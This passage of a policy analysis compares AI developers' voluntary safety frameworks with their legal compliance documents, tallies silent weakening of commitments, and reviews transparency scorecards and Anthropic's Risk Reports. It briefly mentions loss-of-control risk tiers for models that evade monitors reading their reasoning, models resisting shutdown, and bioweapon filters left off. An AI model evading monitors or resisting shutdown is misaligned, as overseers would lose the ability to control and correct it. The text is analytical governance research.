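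As Zhu notes, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The compliance framework is stricter in this respect because it has no such exception. It also covers loss of control in more detail, including a tier for models that can reliably escape detection even when monitors read their written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

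OpenAI does not firmly promise outside testing in either document. In its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, the company committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Zhu found that OpenAI left this to its own discretion in the 2025 version and did not list the change among the 12 items in its changelog. OpenAI had weakened the commitment 13 months before it wrote a compliance document. By contrast, Anthropic changed its voluntary policy in April 2026 to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

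The compliance documents give more detail on security and incidents than the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's lists its protections for model weights, including multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found only illustrative examples of security controls in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's compliance framework covers incident response, but its policy has no section on it.

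OpenAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" but does not list the deadlines, so the promise gives readers little to check. The wording suits a document covering several legal regimes because it is correct under all of them and will stay correct if a legislature changes its deadline. OpenAI also claims "27/7/365" incident response, presumably meaning 24 hours a day. Its legal department oversees revisions of the document, but evidently nobody caught the error before publication.

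### Union or minimum

A company that merges its obligations could include everything that any of the regimes requires, or only what they all require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes the first approach. METR wrote the August 2025 version around the EU code, then added California's requirements in November, including a section on risks from internal use, aiming to meet or exceed both. A key shows which regime each passage comes from. METR does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a document could satisfy both regimes and still be inadequate.

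The labs' compliance documents come closer to combining the requirements of the different regimes than to meeting only the minimum. OpenAI's definition of loss of control covers both the European concept, an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Californian one, which includes a model evading its developer's control or committing what would be a crime if a human did it. OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk is less complete because its examples include incidents with more than 50 deaths but it omits serious injuries, which California also counts.

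Harmful manipulation is a good test of whether a compliance document goes beyond what the two regimes share, because only the EU code covers it. The code makes it one of four risks that developers must manage by default, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. The National Law Review's summary of California's list of catastrophic risks does not include it. Anthropic and OpenAI both include manipulation in their documents, but neither treats it as fully as the other risks.

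OpenAI defines the risk of manipulation but gives no tiers for it and describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model in use may work better than testing it before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on accounts and audiences that do not exist in a laboratory, but some testing is possible. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations for manipulation, including work with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

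OpenAI's examples of manipulation are mostly campaigns aimed at the public, such as election interference. METR's template, which draws on the code, also covers manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers". A model that persuaded one minister to make a disastrous decision would fit METR's wording more clearly than OpenAI's.

Anthropic seems to have added manipulation risks in stages. Its December 2025 announcement listed the other three groups of risks but not manipulation. In March 2026 it introduced what its changelog calls "nascent" tiers for manipulation. A plausible reason is that Anthropic wrote first for California's January deadline and then for European enforcement, which was due to start in August. In 2025 it had expected less need for a separate text, describing the EU's mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

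A combined compliance document can still limit some duties to certain places. OpenAI says it will update a model report when events undermine its reasons for accepting a risk, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. This limit matters little for a model sold both in Europe and elsewhere, but the promise would not cover a model that OpenAI kept out of Europe.

### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did

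Zhu's collection contains companion documents only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI instead revised the frameworks they already had.

Google added harmful manipulation to its voluntary framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April, with more capability levels and a section on governance. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges it an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and finds little outside accountability. California requires developers to address governance, so the law may have prompted Google to add the section without giving it much substance. Google issued no press release for this version, as it had for earlier ones, but added a note to its September announcement (Google DeepMind,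 2025).

Microsoft's framework has been called the *Frontier Governance Framework* since February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI used the same name. The first version committed Microsoft to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every twelve months, and Zhu quotes its explanation that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU code both require a yearly review. Microsoft evidently adopted the legal minimum as its own standard, although the commitment covered only how often to discuss improvements.

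Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision in the study. Meta also changed its response to a model in the high-risk category from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which requires strong evidence that the mitigations will withstand attack. Meta stated this change in its changelog.

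xAI rewrote its single document for each regime in turn. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) presented it as complying with the Californian law and divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI (2026) adopted the EU code's four risks, with footnotes crediting the code. Three of them have their own subsections on how xAI addresses them. Harmful manipulation, the only one that California does not cover, has none.

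The June version covers more risks but drops a numerical limit on dishonesty. The December version had required xAI's models to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before deployment. xAI replaced this limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that contain no figures. According to Zhu, xAI did not publish a description of its changes.

Some of xAI's new text closely matches OpenAI's, which came out a month earlier. Two consecutive sentences on accepting risk, totaling 53 words, are identical. In the second, both companies write that they review "the risk tiers" for each category. OpenAI's document defines such tiers, but xAI's sections on risk do not. The documents also share a sentence on the evidence for confirming test results, but OpenAI's version lists expert red-teaming, expert consultations and outside evaluations, while xAI's lists only expert red-teaming.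 xAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines".

xAI most likely adapted OpenAI's document, although both companies could have worked from the same unpublished draft. Similar practices alone would not explain the overlap, because xAI's document refers to something it does not contain. Reusing text makes the reports look more alike, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the companies manage risk in the same way.

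### Commitments that moved and versions that disappeared

A company with two documents can take a commitment out of one and keep it in the other. Someone who reads only the first will think the company has dropped the commitment, while someone who reads only the second may not notice that the wording has changed.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included plans for independent checks of its threat models and risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls, and periodic attacks by "industry-renowned" expert testers. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, contains none of these plans. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The framework also mentions attempted break-ins and outside risk assessments, but it omits the sampling and the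 testers' qualifications, so Anthropic could meet it with a less demanding audit.

In its long account of the February revision, Anthropic does not connect the missing audits to the compliance framework. The move is therefore a silent revision, a material change that the developer does not identify in its own account. Zhu first classified the commitment as "removed", then changed this to "relocated" after rereading the texts. A security specialist who cared about sampling might still call it removed.

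Zhu found eight relocated commitments across all the revisions that companies gave an account of, and the companies did not clearly identify six of them in those accounts. Some of the eight moved to compliance documents, but the count also includes commitments that remain only in a framework's non-binding recommendations, where a company advises the industry to do something without promising to do it.

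The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions, but when Zhu collected the texts, only the latest was available on Anthropic's portal. Readers could not check the changes Anthropic described against the earlier wording. Private copies of the earlier versions may survive, but researchers should not have to depend on them.

The compliance text that Zhu compared with the old policy dates from July 2026, five months after Anthropic removed the audit commitment from that policy. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to the security section in between, so the passage was probably there all along. Without the earlier versions, readers can't confirm that the commitment was always in at least one of the two documents, or check whether the December 2025 version mentioned manipulation.

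California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Anthropic's changelog goes further by listing individual changes, but such a list is much less useful once the company has taken down the earlier version.

### Protection for ambitious promises, or a weaker enforceable text

The argument for separate documents is that a promise carries legal risk once it becomes enforceable. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a large developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to remove any goal that the company might miss.

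A voluntary policy leaves room for ambitious goals that aren't binding. Anthropic's policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out ambitious projects that the company calls public goals, "not hard commitments". One goal was to launch experimental research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for them. A company that had to put every goal in an enforceable document might have kept this one private. Microsoft, which has only one document, halved the frequency of its reviews to match the law.

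Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework does not remove all the legal risk. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and in Wilson Sonsini's summary that ban is not limited to the compliance framework. Anthropic can miss a goal in its voluntary policy, but it could break the law by falsely claiming to have met it.

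The less favourable reading is that companies have put the commitments that would constrain them most where no regulator can enforce them. The evidence is strongest at OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to specific risk levels while its compliance framework leaves more to judgement. OpenAI says it designed the compliance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". Anthropic's promise of outside review for its Risk Reports is also in its voluntary policy.

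But ambitious promises have not always survived in voluntary policies. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic removed its voluntary policy's commitment to pause training on its own if it lacked the required safeguards. It explained that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. If the policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a justification, which it did anyway, but would not have prevented the change. Enforceability would have mattered only if Anthropic had broken the promise before removing it.

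The enforceable texts are stronger in some ways. They cover more risks, and OpenAI's lacks the exception that applies when rivals are less careful. Their main weakness is that many promises depend on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", which the company interprets. OpenAI's two documents don't yet show whether separation helps a voluntary policy stay ambitious, because the newest Preparedness Framework in Zhu's collection dates from April 2025.

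From 2028, the document a developer uses to comply with Illinois's law will also determine what an outside auditor must check. If Anthropic and OpenAI use their compliance frameworks, the auditor will have no duty to check whether they kept the promises in their voluntary policies.

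## Whether published safety content has thinned

Google DeepMind's framework once gave a numerical example for one of its warning signs for automated research, AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company replaced this with less precise wording, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The same revision broadened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

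Page counts are a poor measure of whether safety content has thinned. Better measures are how specific the commitments are, whether they include numbers, whether the company publishes its test results, and whether an outsider has verified them. A company can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, and no single study covers all four.

### What became of 710 commitments

The most detailed evidence concerns safety frameworks. Only seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had issued more than one labelled version of their framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven companies, defining a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may".

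Zhu checked each commitment in the older version against the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the newer version as additions. A change was material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a given result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

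Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The company had announced a change if someone who read only that account would know what had changed and in which direction. It had partly announced the change if the account named only the commitment or the general kind of commitment. All other changes were silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

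strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, contained 41 commitments. In the second, from April 2025, OpenAI weakened or removed 30 of them, strengthened 2 and added 10, for a total of 42 material changes. It announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57 percent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24 percent.

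OpenAI announced the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival is less careful, but did not mention a new footnote about models it derives from another model, for example by fine-tuning. Under the footnote, a derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original is below the High risk threshold.

| Revision | New version | Commitments in old version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
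|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, first to second | April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, first to second | February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
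| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, first to second | July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |
| All | | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the companies failed to identify 64 percent of material changes on the strict reading and 30 percent on the lenient one. The difference comes from changes that a company mentioned only in general terms. Google DeepMind's removal of a number is one of these, since the company said only that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The rates also depend on how the changes are grouped. When Zhu grouped them by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced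 any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent.

Longer accounts of revisions were not always clearer. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision but left two-thirds of the changes unidentified on the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five other revisions, which show every change in the text. Zhu examined one of these copies and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted or were unclear about two of them.

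Companies sometimes change a framework without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with an altered text under the same number. The original had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and Meta deleted the words "match or".

The direction of changes to companies' safety frameworks is better evidence of thinning than whether changelogs mention those changes. When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it 75 percent of the time. That figure excludes 173 additions, a third of which are Meta's. With those included, the companies made 230 changes that loosened their frameworks and 250 that tightened or extended them.

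By a simple count, the frameworks gained slightly more than they lost. The count is crude because it gives a new promise to describe a procedure the same weight as an old promise to stop training. It also depends on how mixed changes are counted. Excluding the 54 changes that went in both directions lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent.

Weakened commitments were harder to spot from the companies' accounts than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings less clearly.

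Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit changes. The people who write them may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain omissions in general, but not why changelogs omit weakened commitments more often than other changes. Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that keep up appearances does predict that difference. Zhu does not infer deliberate concealment, since staff may be keener to write about the new procedures they have built.

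California has required developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since January 2026. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it. Across all twelve pairs, the share of weakenings fell from 78 to 72 percent. There are too few revisions to read much into either difference, but the new duty has not visibly made changelogs more complete.

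### How far to trust the coding

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and several language models coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. The same model repeated the full coding three times, and fresh copies of it recoded the 249 rows where any of those runs differed from Zhu's coding. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

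All these models come from Anthropic, so they could share the same blind spots. Anthropic also wrote more than a quarter of the older commitments they coded. Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disagreements, so the checks show that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that an independent person would have reached the same result.

Agreement was high on whether a change was material and on its direction, but lower on whether the company had announced it. On that question, the two outside models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Both scores are below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced".

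The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent during the checks, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, so the lenient figure is best treated as approximate. Zhu also did not trace two revisions that have ordinary explanations, Anthropic's of March 2025 and Google DeepMind's of February 2025. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

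Frameworks contain promises, and Zhu excluded system cards. Evidence on test results has to come from studies that score a wider range of documents.

### Three scorecards

The best-known of these is an annual index from researchers mostly at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each item a company disclosed adequately. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

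Much of that fall may come from a change in the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made the rest by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. They also deliberately raised the standard. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

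Still, some losses are real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before explained the stages of training and the purpose of each. Scores fell by very different amounts: 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. IBM and the business software company Writer improved significantly, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

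Most of the indicators concern matters such as training data, energy and the number of users, so a lower total does not necessarily mean less safety content. The indicators on testing are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results of capability tests when they released a model, but only four published results of risk tests. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave outsiders enough material to repeat its risk tests. Because the researchers rewrote the risk indicators in 2025, these numbers do not measure whether companies disclose less than before.

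The evidence on the White House commitments of 2023 covers only one point in time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

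The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, so a company with excellent security could still score zero.

Disclosure on this subject may have improved since then. In 2025, Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies and gave eight of them a point for describing how they prevent theft of their model weights. Some of those eight published the information because the researchers had asked for it. The improvement is uncertain because the two studies cover different companies and apply different tests.

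The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. From the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, the Chinese developer Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+, while Anthropic (C+), Google DeepMind (C) and Alibaba Cloud (D−) kept their grades.

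These grades depend on how companies behave as well as what they publish. Two new indicators in this edition concern safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall even if it disclosed more. The experts' comments on safety frameworks address published content more directly. They observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. They also found that the first four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

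This matches Zhu's account, in which frameworks grow while their firmest promises weaken. The support is partly independent because the graders were people and did not use Zhu's codebook, but they judged many of the same texts.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which has the heaviest weakening in the table, has also begun to publish far more. When it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it issued the first of its Risk Reports. It said these would go further than system cards, which analyse only some dimensions of risk.

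The August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic admitted a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. Since May 2025, it had released models with classifiers, separate filters that block requests for help building such weapons. These filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

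The blogger thezvi had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that almost all of the 186 pages were meaningfully new and that Anthropic disclosed much that it did not have to. A company that treated the reports as a formality would be unlikely to publish this. The post adds the sensible condition that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst of it.

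Readers can partly check that condition, because METR saw a private version of the same report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

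Anthropic's policy uses a doubling in the speed of AI progress as one of the triggers for stronger safeguards. The company's public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", placed it below that level without showing how close it was, and was consistent with a figure of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

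A 186-page report can therefore describe a serious lapse openly but give only a vague account of the number that would require the company to act. The omitted text was short, and leaving it out could not have saved much time, because Anthropic had already written the fuller account for the private version.

Outside review has made such gaps easier to find. METR had also examined the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text as its updated review described (METR, 2026). But a reviewer with wide access cannot always share what it learns. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that it had relied on redacted material. The public now gets more verification than earlier reports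 offered, but still has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Do companies under more regimes disclose less?

If fatigue were the main cause of thinning, companies with many reports to write should disclose less than companies with few. The table compares companies by which of four voluntary regimes they joined: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code of practice and the first round of Hiroshima reports. Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, which the table counts as joining.

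| Company | Regimes joined, of 4 | Future of Life Institute grade for risk assessment, 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Wan and colleagues' risk indicators met in 2025, of 5 | Change in total transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | C+ | B− | 3 | −5 |
| OpenAI | 4 | C+ | C+ | 3 | −14 |
| Google | 4 | C+ | C | 1 | −6 |
| Amazon | 4 | Not graded | Not graded | 2 | −2 |
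| Meta | 2 | D+ | C− | 1 | −29 |
| xAI | 2 | D− | D | 0 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | 2 | F | F | 0 | −37 |
| Z.ai | 1 | F | D− | Not scored | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0 | F | D− | 0 | Not scored in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | F | 1 | Not scored in 2024 |

The companies that joined all four regimes have the best grades, and their transparency scores fell by about 7 points on average, compared with 33 for Meta and Mistral. This is the opposite of what fatigue would produce. The table leaves out the institute's grades for information sharing because taking part in the Hiroshima, Seoul and EU schemes counts towards them, so including them would exaggerate the contrast.

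Other evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include most of the heavily regulated developers, ranked in the top six. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies.

None of this proves that joining more regimes improves disclosure. Careful companies may be more willing to join, and large companies have the resources for both more pledges and more safety staff. Anthropic might have published even more with fewer forms to complete. The comparison makes it unlikely that the number of regimes explains why some companies disclose so much less than others, but it can't rule out a smaller effect within each company.

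The timing of the framework revisions is a better test of that effect. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 of its 73 commitments in October 2024, before the Hiroshima questionnaire opened and the EU code or California's law existed. Google DeepMind loosened only 6 of 39 in April 2026, when all three were in place. Meta and Microsoft each loosened fewer than a quarter of theirs in 2026.

Two revisions fit the fatigue explanation better. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 of its 41 commitments in the same week that it filed its first Hiroshima report. Anthropic loosened 56 of its 69 commitments in February 2026, soon after writing its first compliance framework. But Anthropic also wrote its 14,000-word account, a roadmap and the first Risk Report for that revision, which suggests it was not trying to save effort. Some of its commitments had also moved into the compliance framework.

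The clearest sign of fatigue is the drop in participation in the transparency index itself. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025, as the Hiroshima questionnaire and the EU code arrived, only 7 of 23 did. Anthropic took part in 2024 but not in 2025. One company that declined told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy, although others gave different reasons, such as not seeing themselves as AI developers.

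A stretched policy team would first drop an academic questionnaire with 100 indicators and no legal force. The public loses information when that happens, because companies that engaged corrected or added information on about 19 indicators each and gained almost 10 points on average. But Google, OpenAI and Amazon, which answer to the same regimes as Anthropic, all submitted reports in 2025. AI21 Labs also took part, although it is one of the likelier cases of reporting fatigue. It stopped publishing energy and carbon figures that take work to calculate, and it has not filed a second Hiroshima report.

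### Competition, lawsuits and security

Competition is the explanation with the best direct evidence, because Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its own research would be valuable to a rival. Anthropic could also have a second motive, because the same information might alarm regulators or investors.

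The index results also fit this explanation. Companies publish capability scores, which help sell a model, three times as often as they publish the results of risk tests. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most of it. Fatigue would not explain this pattern, because the figure is a single number whether the model is large or small.

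Competition can weaken promises as well as disclosures. The Future of Life Institute notes that some companies now make their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do. In its changelog, OpenAI announced a similar clause about rivals' safeguards. These are deliberate policy changes, and a shorter reporting form would not reverse them.

Fear of lawsuits explains some omissions that competition does not. Developers are defending copyright cases over their training data, and anything they publish about its sources could help the plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's risks could also expose its developer to claims from people the model harms. By contrast, every company in their index publishes its terms of use, which can help it defend itself in court.

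Legal risk does not always lead companies to disclose less. Anthropic published an account of its missing filters even though future plaintiffs could clearly use it against the company. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may encourage such disclosures, because it makes it legally risky for a company to boast about its safeguards while hiding a known flaw in them. Legal risk can therefore lead a company to say less about what it promises and more about what went wrong, depending on which statement a court is more likely to punish.

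Security is the most respectable reason for withholding information, and it is sometimes the right one. A company should not publish the exact rules of a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and precise descriptions of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them. But general descriptions seem to carry little risk. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other information, yet both describe their protections for model weights well enough to earn the point for disclosing them. Security also does not explain a missing threshold, such as the number that Google DeepMind deleted, because knowing when a company would become alarmed does not help anyone misuse its model.

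Companies under similar pressures still make very different choices about disclosure. IBM scored 95 on the index and xAI 14, which leads Wan and colleagues to conclude that transparency mostly reflects the priority a company gives it. Priority explains only part of the gap, because the two companies' secrets differ in value. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying. A frontier developer that published the same facts about its newest model would reveal much more valuable information.

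## Repetition and vagueness in corporate, climate and modern slavery reports

Listed companies have reported under overlapping rules for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have used software to measure how the text of their reports changed as reporting duties increased. The best record comes from the United States, where listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC decides what most of the report covers, while the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules for the financial statements and their footnotes. Both sets of rules can apply to the same subject, so companies already report under two regimes within a single 10-K.

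### How software measures vagueness

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures how specific companies' risk disclosures are. Software counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divides the total by the number of words. In the paper's example, a company that depends on one supplier could write "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", which contains none of these terms, or "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which contains two in nine words. Accounting students also scored a sample of reports by hand, and their scores were close to the software's.

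*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applied this count and several others to 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013.

| Measure | What the software counts | Median report |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of companies used that year | 29% of words |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% of words |
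| Redundancy | Words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report | 6% of words |
| Specificity | Names, dates, amounts and similar terms | 51 per 1,000 words |
| Hard information | Numbers, leaving out dates and section numbers | 18 per 1,000 words |

These measures count surface features, so they can mislead. An office address counts as specific, but a threshold stated in plain language, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, scores zero. OpenAI's Hiroshima report describes ten schools testing an app in Kenya, and that passage would look more informative than most descriptions of a dangerous capability.

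### Why American annual reports doubled in length

The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Boilerplate and text carried over from the previous year roughly tripled, and the number of words in repeated sentences rose from 800 to nearly 3,300. Specific terms and numbers came to make up a smaller share of the report.

To find out which subjects had grown, Dyer and colleagues used software that groups words that tend to occur together. It sorted the text into 150 topics, three of which grew far more than the rest:

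- Fair value, meaning estimates of what assets are currently worth, grew by about 4,300 words. An accounting standard on the subject became compulsory for financial years starting after mid-November 2007.
- Internal controls, a company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts, grew by about 2,200 words. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required reports on these from 2004.
- Risk factors grew by about 2,100 words. The SEC required a separate section on them from 2005.

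No other topic grew by more than 600 words, and each of the three grew sharply when its rule took effect. The accounting board issued 44 pronouncements between 1996 and 2009, but only the one on fair value added much text. The growth in text therefore depended more on which requirements were issued than on how many.

The three topics together added almost 10,000 words to the typical report, while the median report grew by about 27,000, so the researchers' conclusion that these topics explain virtually all of the growth seems too strong. Much of the remaining growth may be in topics that only some companies discuss, where it would barely affect a topic's median. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advised caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding, because the study takes such a high-level view.

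The new text was vaguer than the old, as the medians for each subject show:

| Subject | Boilerplate | Sticky text | Specific terms per 1,000 words | Numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 1 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 4 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 19 | 6 |
| Everything outside the compliance topics | 23% | 65% | 54 | 19 |

The share of specific text in a report can fall even if companies remove no specific facts. Dyer and colleagues' estimates imply that specificity fell from roughly 58 to 46 specific terms per 1,000 words over the period. At those rates, a report of 23,000 words would contain about 1,300 specific terms and one of 50,000 words about 2,300. The researchers also found that companies added material but seldom took any out. The added text diluted the specific facts and made them harder to find.

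### What caused the growth in boilerplate

Repeated sentences account for only about 2,500 of the 27,000 extra words, or 9 percent. Repetition's true share is higher, because the software detects only word-for-word repetition and the three fast-growing topics appear in as many as five sections of a report.

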